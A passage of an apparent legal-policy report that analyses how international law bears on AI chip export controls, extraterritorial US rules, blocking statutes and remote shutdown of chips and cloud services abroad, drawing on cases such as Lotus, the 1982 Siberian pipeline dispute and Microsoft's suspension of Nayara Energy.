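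China sponsors this series of resolutions, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in a 2024 working paper that the purpose was to protect every state's "legal and legitimate right" to the peaceful use of science and technology. This is a direct legal claim, and the 2024 text also expresses concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to developing countries. Support was thin at first, with fewer than half of the UN's members voting for the General Assembly's 2021 resolution of the same name, which passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The operative part of the 2024 resolution urges states not to maintain restrictions that conflict with "the obligations undertaken", so the restrictions it covers depend on what states have already promised.

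Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not forced anyone to sell a particular reactor. Major exporters co-ordinate their nuclear sales through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, and are especially reluctant to transfer uranium enrichment technology. Importers have complained for decades that this breaks the treaty's bargain, and they can at least cite Article IV's promise of co-operation on peaceful nuclear energy.

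No comparable treaty exists for AI. States have not agreed to limit military AI or open their data centres to inspectors in exchange for chips. The nearest equivalent was the American offer to double a middle-tier country's quota if it aligned its export controls, but the United States set those terms and could withdraw them unilaterally. Turkey's president called for a UN convention on AI in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) also describes an appeal by Finland and Norway, supported by 22 leaders, for common standards and for testing frontier models before release. The appeal resembles the duties in a nuclear-style bargain, but it does not promise technology in return.

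### What China and developing countries ask for

In October 2023, the same month that the United States announced tighter chip controls, China published its main statement of principle, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China proposed that every country, whatever its size, power or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and disrupting supply chains through monopolies and unilateral coercive measures.

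Most of this concerns the freedom to develop AI rather than a claim to be supplied. The initiative does call for sharing AI knowledge and making technology available under open-source terms, but it presents this as a proposal for co-operation. China used similar wording in July 2026. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) upholds each country's right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, and adds that "no country should be forced to take sides". A right to choose among suppliers would help a government that Washington was pressing to reject Chinese equipment, but not one to which no supplier will sell.

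On 24 November 2026, five days after the latest American chip rule took effect, Fu told the Security Council that states must safeguard "the legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes". Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he also opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty.

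Developing countries have mostly asked for help and a say in the rules. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Group of 77 and China (2026) asked there for technology transfer, training, fair access to data and digital infrastructure, and "innovative voluntary financing options". Their statement did not mention export controls or claim that anyone was legally obliged to supply chips. Because they asked for voluntary funding, they probably do not regard it as legally owed to them. The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, reported growing agreement that access to relevant technologies is essential, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which also records calls for investment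 and partnership.

Developing countries made similar arguments in New York that September. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said AI must be governed by "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The Congolese foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

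Some countries are also organising outside the UN. In July 2026 China and 28 other states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and eight more soon joined. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia were among the founders, four months before the United States introduced chip licences for them. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as training, joint research, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. These could widen access in practice, but none requires anyone to provide members with compute.

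### The freedom to choose customers

Restricting states can answer that they are sovereign equals too. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that a state may generally stop trading when it sees fit unless it has promised otherwise. A duty to sell chips to every peaceful buyer would give other governments a claim on the supplying state's industry and oblige that state to accept their assurances about how they would use the chips.

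Many developing countries have their own reasons to defend this freedom. The Democratic Republic of Congo, the world's largest producer of cobalt, suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. Indonesia bans exports of raw nickel ore so that companies process it there. At the UN in 2026, the Congolese and South African governments both linked AI to their minerals, and South Africa wants more of the processing done in Africa. If sovereign equality obliged the owner of a vital input to share it, chip companies could demand cobalt on the same terms.

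This reply does not answer a moral objection made in a Cairo Review article, which draws on three philosophers. Aaron James's work suggests that trade should bring fair gains to everyone who takes part, Laura Valentini's that severe economic coercion fails to respect people as equals, and Charles Beitz's that countries which depend on one another owe each other a fair share of essential resources. The article accepts that national security is a legitimate concern and does not ask for unrestricted access. It calls for governments to check whether their controls achieve their security aims, although a restriction that fails this check can still be lawful.

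### Reasons, consultation and review

Kumar ends with a more modest request that suppliers publish the principles behind their classifications, give affected states a meaningful part in setting them, and provide some procedure for review. No general rule of international law currently requires this for export controls, but there is a precedent in trade law.

In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization ruled that the United States had arbitrarily applied a ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand had brought the complaint. The appeals body accepted the ban's aim but objected to how it was applied, partly because the countries received no hearing, no written reasons and no chance of review. The United States improved the procedure and kept the ban, and in 2001 the appeals body upheld it against a challenge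 by Malaysia. The ruling depended on the words of a trade treaty, so it creates no duty under the Charter. A similar duty for restrictions on chips might get a country a fairer hearing, but it would not guarantee supply.

The November 2026 chip rule partly meets Kumar's standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it singled out the five countries because of the risk of diversion, and it is taking public comments. But the Commerce Secretary can add a country after consulting only other American officials, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual statutory route to judicial review. Malaysia can therefore submit a comment, as any company can, but it is not guaranteed a hearing and has no neutral body to test the evidence against it.

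Giving other governments a larger role has disadvantages for the supplier. Kumar's favoured example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that co-ordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It replaced a Cold War bloc in 1996, brought in more countries and publishes its control lists. But it works by consensus, and Kumar acknowledges that Russia has effectively blocked new controls on emerging technologies since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its allies responded by acting outside the group. They would find a right to be consulted easier to accept than a right to consent, because a target state could veto controls on itself if its consent were required.

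## Control over foreign-made chips and data centres in third countries

A state may generally decide whom it sells to, but it needs a separate legal basis to give orders to a foreign seller. When the United States forbids a Taiwanese factory to supply a Brazilian data centre, it is regulating a sale between two foreign companies.

To control foreign-made chips and data centres in third countries, a state needs jurisdiction, the authority to make and enforce rules. The Charter does not define how far jurisdiction extends. Customary law sets the limits, which follow from sovereign equality, because a state that could legislate at will for another's companies would be treating that state as a subordinate. A restriction can exceed these limits without coercing anyone, so Brazil has an argument even if it cannot show that the United States is trying to change Brazilian policies.

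### One chip from design to data centre

Suppose a company in Singapore designs an AI chip with software from an American supplier. A foundry in Taiwan makes the chip, and the Singaporean company sells it to a Brazilian-owned data centre in São Paulo. The chip contains no American parts and has never been in the United States. The sale still needs an American licence, because the United States claims authority at every step:

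| Step | What the United States claims |
|---|---|
| The American supplier provides the design software | The software is American, so US export law applies to it at home and abroad |
| The foundry makes the chip | The chip is a "direct product" of controlled US software or technology; essential factory equipment that is itself such a product can also create the link |
| The designer ships the chip to São Paulo | The chip performs above a set level, and the rule for advanced chips covers every destination |
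| The data centre resells the chip or rents it to a new customer | The chip remains under US control, so a transfer within Brazil may need a licence too |

Voetelink (2023) explains in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* that the foreign direct product rule covers an item only if it meets one test for the product and another for its destination or user. A separate American rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts, but usually only if those parts make up at least 10 or 25 per cent of the product's value. That rule would not normally cover a $100,000 machine with $8,000 of controlled parts. The foreign direct product rule has no such minimum because it depends on how a company made the product, not on what the product contains.

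The United States introduced the foreign direct product rule in 1959 to control products made with its sensitive technology during the Cold War. In 2020 it first used the rule against a single company, the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei. Versions for Russia, Belarus, advanced computing in China, and Iran followed. Voetelink lists nine versions as of 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added more.

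The agency enforces several of these controls through the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. A footnote beside a company's name can extend the licence requirement to goods made abroad. When the agency listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, it gave them "footnote 4" status. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, foundries then needed an American licence to send these companies the chips made for them.

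Companies that ignore the rule risk fines, prosecution and the loss of American supplies. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for supplying Huawei with ordinary drives that most customers could buy without a licence. Seagate also had a large business in California, which gave American regulators more leverage than they would have over a company with no American assets.

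### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

International lawyers discuss four main grounds on which a state may regulate:

- Territory, which covers what happens within its borders, including acts that someone begins abroad and completes there.
- Nationality, which covers its own citizens and companies wherever they are.
- Protection of the state, which covers foreigners abroad who threaten its security or basic functions, for example by spying or counterfeiting its currency.
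- Effects, which covers foreign conduct that directly and substantially affects its territory, such as a cartel that raises prices there. This is the most disputed ground.

The leading case is the *Lotus* (1927), named after a French steamer that hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over a Frenchman's conduct on a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, split six to six and decided for Turkey on its president's casting vote.

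The judges held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. American officers therefore cannot raid a Taiwanese foundry on their own authority. But the judges also gave states wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad unless a specific rule forbids it. On that approach, if Brazil objected to American controls, it would have to identify a rule that prohibits them.

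Many lawyers now reject this presumption. Voetelink, for example, accepts extraterritorial rules only if there is a genuine link between the state and what it regulates. The facts of *Lotus* also support the United States less than the judges' broad language suggests. The collision killed people on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish territory. The sale from Singapore to São Paulo has no comparable connection with US territory.

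### Whether the chip rule fits any of these grounds

Territorial jurisdiction lets the United States control exports of its software and machines, but it does not easily extend to what a foreign foundry later makes with them. Jurisdiction based on nationality covers some of those products. Nvidia is an American company, so the United States may forbid it to sell to China even if the chips travel there directly from Taiwan. Control is harder to justify when no party to the transaction is American, as with the Singaporean designer, or when a Malaysian company resells Nvidia chips that it already owns.

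The effects ground fits these controls poorly. A sale between Singapore and Brazil does no direct harm in the United States. The harm the US government fears would occur only if others later decided to divert the chip, train a dangerous model on it and use the model against American targets. This makes the effect much more remote than a cartel's effect on prices.

The remaining ground is protection of the state, and Voetelink concludes that American security concerns can in principle justify the rule on this basis. He thinks, though, that the United States should give better reasons for its decisions if it wants other states to accept them. He notes that recent extensions of the rule met little international criticism.

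Critics in the United States agree that this ground could cover military goods for military users, but they argue that the Entity List versions probably breach international law or soon will. They object mainly because these versions apply to almost any type of product. For example, a French company could need an American licence to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese computer maker if a factory had used controlled American equipment to make the cleaner's chips. Washington could have put such appliances on its list of controlled goods if it considered them dangerous.

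The critics also cite the November 2025 deal with China over rare earths. In their view, a government that trades a restriction for an economic concession cannot claim in good faith that security requires that restriction.

The vacuum cleaner example is hard to answer. The argument about the deal is weaker, because weapons also contain rare earths and governments often give up one security measure to obtain another. Neither argument weakens the rule for advanced AI chips very much, because that rule applies only to products that the United States has singled out for their performance.

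Defenders of American practice also argue that a state does not exercise jurisdiction over anyone else by cutting off its own market. On this view, the United States only decides whom to supply with machines and software, and a foundry that wants to serve blacklisted customers can do without them. This is convincing if the foundry only loses future American supplies. It does not explain fines or prison sentences, which punish people for breaking a law and so presuppose that the law applied to them. It is also less convincing for machines that a foundry bought before 2020, when the United States had not yet attached the newer conditions to their use.

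### The Siberian pipeline dispute

Western governments argued over the same question in 1982. European companies were supplying turbines and compressors for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to independent foreign companies that used American technology under licence. Several European manufacturers made turbine parts under licence from General Electric, so the ban threatened contracts they had already signed.

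European governments told their companies to deliver. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and the first of them left Le Havre by ship in August. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four companies from complying with the American ban. The United States retaliated by banning the supply of American goods and technology to companies that had shipped equipment.

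On 12 August the European Communities, the predecessor of the EU, sent Washington a detailed legal protest. They argued that the ban was unlawful because it regulated what non-American companies did outside the United States. Citing a 1970 judgment of the International Court of Justice, they said a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, not on who owns it. They added that goods and technology have no nationality, so American know-how in a German turbine did not give the United States authority over the German manufacturer.

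The Communities also rejected the other possible grounds, which were that European exports to the Soviet Union threatened American security in the required sense or had direct effects in the United States. They objected to the United States encouraging contract clauses in which foreign companies promised to obey US export law, because they thought governments should not use private agreements as instruments of foreign policy.

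A Dutch court reached a similar conclusion in September. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones, ground sensors for oil and gas surveys. Sensor refused to deliver them because they were bound for the Soviet Union and the American ban applied. The president of the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver or pay 10,000 guilders a day.

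The judge treated Sensor as Dutch because it was incorporated and based in the Netherlands, relying partly on a treaty between the Netherlands and the United States. He found that American foreign policy towards the Soviet Union did not fall within the protection ground for jurisdiction. He also could not see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects in the United States. This reasoning covered only goods that did not originate in the United States, so it leaves room for American control over the re-export of American products.

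Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982, after talks with allies about a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc. The United States did not concede that the ban had been unlawful, and no international court ruled on it. The Sensor judgment came from a single national judge in urgent proceedings. The Communities' protest is better evidence of customary law than that judgment, because ten states objected on legal grounds and several of them acted on the objection at the time.

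### The November 2026 rule

The pipeline precedent has little bearing on exports from American territory or on Nvidia's foreign sales, because the United States may regulate acts on its own territory and acts by its own companies. The precedent matters more for what foreign owners do with chips they already have. As Morrison Foerster explains, the November 2026 controls can bind a chip's current owner even if that owner had no part in the original sale.

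Suppose a Norwegian company buys 1,000 used H100s from a bank in Oslo and rents them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. If the control applies as written, the arrangement needs an American licence, even though the companies and the chips are all in Norway and none of the companies is American. The buyer may never have signed a contract promising to obey US export law, so the United States cannot simply rely on its consent.

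The United States has a better argument than it had in 1982 that its controls protect the state. Reagan was responding to events in Poland, whereas the November rule covers a defined class of chips, sets a minimum volume of computing power and exempts recommender systems. But the licence requirement depends on where a customer's parent company is based, not on what the customer does, so the carmaker needs permission to simulate crashes just as a military contractor would to simulate missiles. The United States replies that outsiders cannot easily see what a customer is computing, and that the agency can still approve harmless uses.

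Companies with American headquarters have a separate exemption from the new country licences, which raises doubt about the purpose of the rules. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would benefit in Singapore. The exemption has a security rationale, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives them a commercial advantage over their competitors.

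Existing contracts are another source of dispute, as they were in 1982. Garekar reports that data centres in the region could legally sell computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the agency acted in November. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

The United States can probably defend its control over American sellers and has a reasonable case for controlling foreign clusters with a credible military use. Its authority over ordinary commercial computing between foreign companies is doubtful. The United States could rely on the *Lotus* presumption, and a state such as Norway on the requirement of a genuine link.

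### What the affected governments said

China objected the day after the United States announced the rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". In American law, the second term means a court's power over defendants from elsewhere, but Chinese officials use it for American rules that they think reach too far abroad. Guo also accused Washington of interfering with China's normal trade with other countries and breaking understandings between the two governments.

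Guo complained in legal terms, but his reported remarks did not name a treaty or customary rule that the United States had broken. Malaysia also has a stronger jurisdictional claim than China when the United States tells a data centre in Malaysia to turn away a Chinese customer, because the United States is regulating conduct on Malaysian territory.

In AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should follow the American rules because the chips were strategic assets. He planned to ask Washington for clarification on licences and on services to third parties, and then to inform all 117 approved data centre projects. His only complaint was about evidence: he said "we cannot simply accuse", because Malaysia had received no proof that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips in breach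 of American rules.

Days earlier, Johari had said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Such a law could give the United States much of the oversight it wants without raising the same jurisdictional problem, because Malaysia would be regulating its own territory.

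Singapore said it was studying the measure and exploring with American officials how its companies could keep "trusted access". It also said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, including export controls. This comes close to treating the American rules as legitimate, although Singapore did not say that international law makes them binding on companies in its territory. It has been using its own law to investigate suspected false declarations about server purchases, and its home affairs ministry complained that American authorities had given little help.

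Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" for the rule and would examine data centres more closely because it did not want to become a transit point for chips bound for China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the licences could affect both the Brazilian federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through an incentive programme. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that the government was assessing the impact and that the restrictions also cover chips made outside the United States.

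These five governments' reported responses are political and practical, and none of the governments is reported to have called the rule unlawful. Their silence on legality could eventually count as acceptance, since the rule names them and they were able to react. Malaysia's instruction to comply is stronger evidence of acceptance than silence. But three weeks is a short time, and all five depend on American chips and face the threat of further restrictions if they tolerate evasion. They may have thought that a legal protest would do them more harm than good.

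### Blocking laws in the EU and China

A government that objects to certain foreign rules can pass a blocking law, which forbids companies to obey them. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996, in response to American laws that penalised foreigners for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. European companies may not comply with the foreign laws it lists unless the European Commission authorises them to. They can sue to recover losses that those laws cause them, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws.

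The EU blocking statute applies only to the laws it lists. The list as updated in 2018, after the United States had left the Iran nuclear agreement, covered American measures on Cuba and Iran but not the chip controls. A Dutch data centre operator that refused a Chinese customer because of those controls would not have breached the 2018 version of the statute.

Even for listed laws, enforcement is difficult because European companies often need the American market. Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch in 2018, after the United States restored sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bank could rely on the blocking statute in a German court. If the evidence suggested that the company was obeying American sanctions, it would have to prove that it had another reason for cancelling. But the Court of Justice told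 the German court to consider whether reversing the cancellation would cause the company disproportionate economic losses.

China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021. The rules cover foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies or citizens from doing normal business with a third state, in breach of international law and basic principles of international relations. Chinese companies must report such restrictions within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance with the foreign law, grant exemptions and support companies that suffer losses. A Chinese company can also sue another party that harms it by obeying the foreign law.

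The November 2026 rule resembles the situation the Chinese rules describe, because it can stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia. A Chinese order against the November 2026 rule would commit China to a more formal legal position than Guo's remarks did, since the Chinese rules refer expressly to a breach of international law. China would then have to explain how its own rare earth controls of October 2025 were different, since they also claimed authority over goods made abroad.

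A blocking law cannot make the United States supply chips. If Brazil forbade its data centres to turn away Chinese customers, operators would risk a penalty for obeying the United States and the loss of American chips for disobeying. France and Britain were in a stronger position in 1982 because the companies they ordered to deliver could already make the equipment.

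## Remote shutdown of chips, cloud services and models abroad

A data centre's operator may own its chips and still depend on the country that supplied them. The software needs updates, customers may use a model that runs overseas, and future chips may accept commands from abroad. European politicians call the power this dependence creates a "kill switch". In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented proposals meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). The phrase can refer to ending a service, withholding updates or disabling equipment on another state's territory, and international law treats these acts differently.

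### Ending a service, withholding updates and sending a command

Suppose a ministry in state B rents computing power from a cloud company in state A and also owns 2,000 AI chips in its own capital. If A orders the company to close the ministry's account on servers in A, B loses a service but its own chips keep working. A has used its power within its own territory, over a company there. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 worked in much the same way. B can argue that A broke a treaty or coerced it, as it could after any refusal to sell, but it cannot easily claim that A violated B's territory. If harmful effects in B were enough for that, every trade embargo would violate the target state's territory.

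A shutdown order is harder to assess when the servers are abroad. If the United States orders an American company to close an account on a server in Ireland, the company is operating its own machine, so Ireland's complaint would be about jurisdiction rather than unauthorized access. A cloud service may also control equipment elsewhere. If a state knew that closing an account would stop the pumps at another state's waterworks, ending the service would be hard to distinguish from switching off the pumps.

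Withholding updates works more slowly. B's 2,000 chips keep running, but nobody fixes new security flaws, and newer models may not work on them. A has only failed to act, which is unlawful if A had a duty to act, for example under a treaty that promised maintenance. Governments sometimes soften this kind of cut-off. Chavez notes that the United States let American users of Kaspersky, a Russian security product it had banned, receive updates for a time, and that it licensed suppliers to keep existing Huawei networks running. In both cases it used its discretion and did not claim to be following a rule.

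A may violate B's territorial sovereignty if its officials send a command that stops the chips in B's capital. Under the *Lotus* rule, a state may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. A's officials would plainly break that rule if they walked into the data centre and unplugged the chips. Governments disagree about whether officials break it when they do the same thing over a network.

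Some proposed chips would blur the line between withholding a licence and sending a shutdown command. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a chip with a "usage allowance" that shrinks with each computation. A government that controlled the allowances could shut down a data centre by letting them run out. It would say that it had merely declined to renew a licence. The affected state could reply that the government had built the shutdown into the chip and then chosen when it would happen. That reply is convincing if the buyer did not know about the allowance, but much less so if the buyer accepted it as a condition of sale.

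### Three positions on sovereignty in cyberspace

A strict rule on sovereignty protects a state's own networks but limits what its spies and cyber forces may do in networks abroad. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains the main legal positions as different answers to this trade-off.

The African Union and France hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is a breach, even if it does no harm. Kurosaki observes that the African Union's 55 member states have overwhelmingly been targets of such operations. In 2024 Austria, whose foreign ministry had suffered a large cyberattack, extended the same reasoning to industrial espionage.

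The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international lawyers convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, requires an effect, which must be physical damage, a loss of function, or interference with inherently governmental functions such as collecting taxes or holding elections. The manual is not binding, but Japan and most Western governments take a similar view.

Britain does not accept that sovereignty has yet become a separate rule for cyber operations. It relies instead on the ban on intervention, which it reads broadly. The United States has left open whether sovereignty is a separate rule, though it acknowledged in 2021 that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

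Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the African and French position. Governments now treat training data and model weights as national assets, and a thief can copy both without damaging anything. This is better evidence of what governments want than of what the law is. Custom requires general practice as well as legal belief, and several of the most capable cyber powers reject the strict rule, leave it open or are often accused of breaking it. Kurosaki replies, relying on the reasoning in the Nicaragua judgment, that a state which denies a breach leaves the rule intact. But intelligence agencies would deny their operations whatever they thought of the law, so their denials reveal little about legal belief. For now, a rule that requires some effect is more likely to be existing law, at least among states that accept a rule at all.

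### One data centre under each position

Suppose officials in state A send a signal that stops all 2,000 chips in a commercial data centre in state B. A week later they send another signal that restarts the chips, which are undamaged. State A has made no demand. In a milder version, the officials only make the chips report their location.

| Position | A obtains the chips' location | A stops the chips for a week |
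|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access (African Union, France) | Breach, unless someone entitled to do so authorised it | Breach, unless someone entitled to do so authorised it |
| Damage, loss of function or interference with government (*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Japan) | No breach | Probably a breach |
| No separate rule (United Kingdom) | No breach | Breach only if it amounts to prohibited intervention |
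| Left open (United States) | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The result under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is only probable because its experts could not agree how serious a loss of function must be. Some thought it must require the repair or replacement of physical parts, which is not needed here. B would have a much stronger case if the data centre processed tax returns for B's government, because A would then have interfered with a governmental function.

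On the British view, B would have to prove coercion. It could do so fairly easily if A had promised to restart the chips once B repealed a law. Without such a demand, B would have to rely on the control model of coercion. Britain has said that preventing a country from providing essential medical services could qualify as coercion, so a shutdown that closed B's hospitals might be unlawful even in the view of a state that rejects a separate rule of sovereignty. A shutdown that only interrupted online shopping for a week would almost certainly not qualify.

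The *Lotus* judgment poses some difficulty for the British position. If state A remotely disables chips smuggled into state B because their owner broke A's export law, A is enforcing that law inside B. The judgment barred states from exercising power on another state's territory, whether or not they caused damage or used coercion. Britain could answer that the judges, writing in 1927, had physical acts in mind.

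The buyer's contract may also matter if it allows the manufacturer to check the chips' location and disable them if anyone moves them. If the buyer is B's government and the official who signed had the authority to do so, B itself has consented. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, valid consent makes an act lawful as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. Consent to a location check would not cover a shutdown, for example, and consent to a shutdown after smuggling would not cover one during a tariff dispute.

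A private company can give up its own rights but not those of the state where it operates. A householder, for example, may invite foreign police officers in but cannot authorise them to arrest someone there. The contract would therefore protect the manufacturer if the buyer sued, but it would help A less if A's officials used the manufacturer's access to enforce A's law. The African Union's wording adds to the uncertainty because it forbids "unauthorized access" without specifying whether the owner or the government must authorise it. Consent is also likely to be missing for the chips A most wants to shut down, since people who buy smuggled chips have usually signed nothing with the manufacturer.

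### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

The best-known real disputes are about services. On 18 July 2025 the EU adopted new sanctions against Russia that listed Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent. The listing froze any assets Nayara had in the EU and banned people and companies under EU jurisdiction from providing it with money or "economic resources". Within days Microsoft suspended the refiner's email, Teams and other office software (Christakis 2025, *When Governments Pull the Plug*).

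Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that Microsoft had cut off its services without notice, that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff, and that Microsoft had applied European law in India, where that law had no force. India's government took a similar position, saying it "does not recognise unilateral sanctions".

The EU listed Nayara on the grounds that its exports helped Russia earn money from oil. Under the European Commission's published guidance, services can count as economic resources, which would explain why a cautious company stopped providing them. Microsoft restored all the services shortly before a court hearing and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. No public evidence shows that the EU ordered Microsoft to suspend or restore the service.

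India would have had a weak claim that its territory was violated, because Nayara lost access to Microsoft's services but nobody is reported to have disabled its own computers. India's better argument is that the EU exceeded its jurisdiction, since an EU sanctions listing in effect decided which email system an Indian refinery could use. But the EU is entitled to tell companies and staff in Europe whom to serve, and Christakis thinks that Microsoft's European subsidiaries or staff were probably involved. India's argument would be strong only for services that Microsoft provided without them.

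Other companies have also cut off services before seeking permission to continue them. In 2019 Adobe announced that it would end its services in Venezuela because of an American executive order, then obtained a licence within weeks and restored them. Amsterdam Trade Bank was solvent but went bankrupt after the United States and Britain sanctioned its Russian parent in 2022, other banks blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could not continue serving it.

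### The prosecutor's email account

The Associated Press reported that in 2025 Microsoft blocked the email account of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the United States sanctioned him over the Court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The American government regarded the Court's actions against Israel as illegitimate. The Associated Press also reported that the sanctions were hampering the Court's work.

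Microsoft's account has changed. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not ceased or suspended its services to the Court. Microsoft later told the British Parliament that the Court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan. According to Chavez, the company corrected this testimony as inaccurate after reporting indicated that it had warned the Court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely. If that reporting is right, Smith's statement could still be literally true, because the Court kept its service by disconnecting Khan.

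The Court is an international organisation with no territory, so it could not claim a breach of territorial sovereignty. The Netherlands, where it sits, could in principle, but the loss of an email account looks like the end of a service rather than interference with Dutch equipment. The American sanctions named Khan, not the Court as a whole. Microsoft therefore had a legal reason to stop serving him, but a threat to cut off everyone else at the Court may have been a precaution that American law did not require.

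### When a company's act counts as the state's

A foreign government can hold the United States or the EU responsible only for conduct that the law attributes to them. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the acts of ministers and officials always count as the state's own, but those of a private company usually do not, even if the state licenses and taxes it. There are exceptions if the law gives the company governmental powers, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own.

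The test for control is hard to meet. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, despite American support for the group, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A government's general influence over a technology company would not meet this test either.

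The directive of June 2026 is easily attributed to the United States because the Commerce Secretary signed it. A foreign government could therefore challenge the order itself without proving anything about Anthropic. Anthropic was also acting on his instructions when it cut off foreign users, but he had not ordered it to cut off American users, as it also did. The cutoff of American users is harder to attribute to the United States, though foreign states would have little reason to complain about it.

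Attribution establishes only who acted, so a government that relied on Fable 5 would still have to show that the order broke a treaty or amounted to coercion.

The Nayara case gives the opposite result. The EU itself listed Nayara, and international law applies similar rules to organisations such as the EU as to states. But if Microsoft received no instruction and suspended service because it judged that serving Nayara was too risky, the suspension was its own decision, and India would have to direct its complaint at the listing. SpaceX also made its own choice when it limited how Ukraine could use Starlink, since Chavez writes that the limits did not require an American order.

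Contracts offer little protection once a government gives an order. Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations, and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop operating there. Chavez thinks such measures can delay a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. He proposes that Washington normally give trusted partners notice and name the legal authority it is using. This would also make a cut-off easier to attribute to the government, which could not present its own decision as a company enforcing its terms of service.

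The same rules would apply to a disabling command. If American regulations required Nvidia to switch off a chip in Malaysia, Nvidia would be acting on instructions and the United States would be responsible. If Nvidia switched it off because the customer had not paid, Malaysia would have no claim against the United States.

### American proposals to track chips

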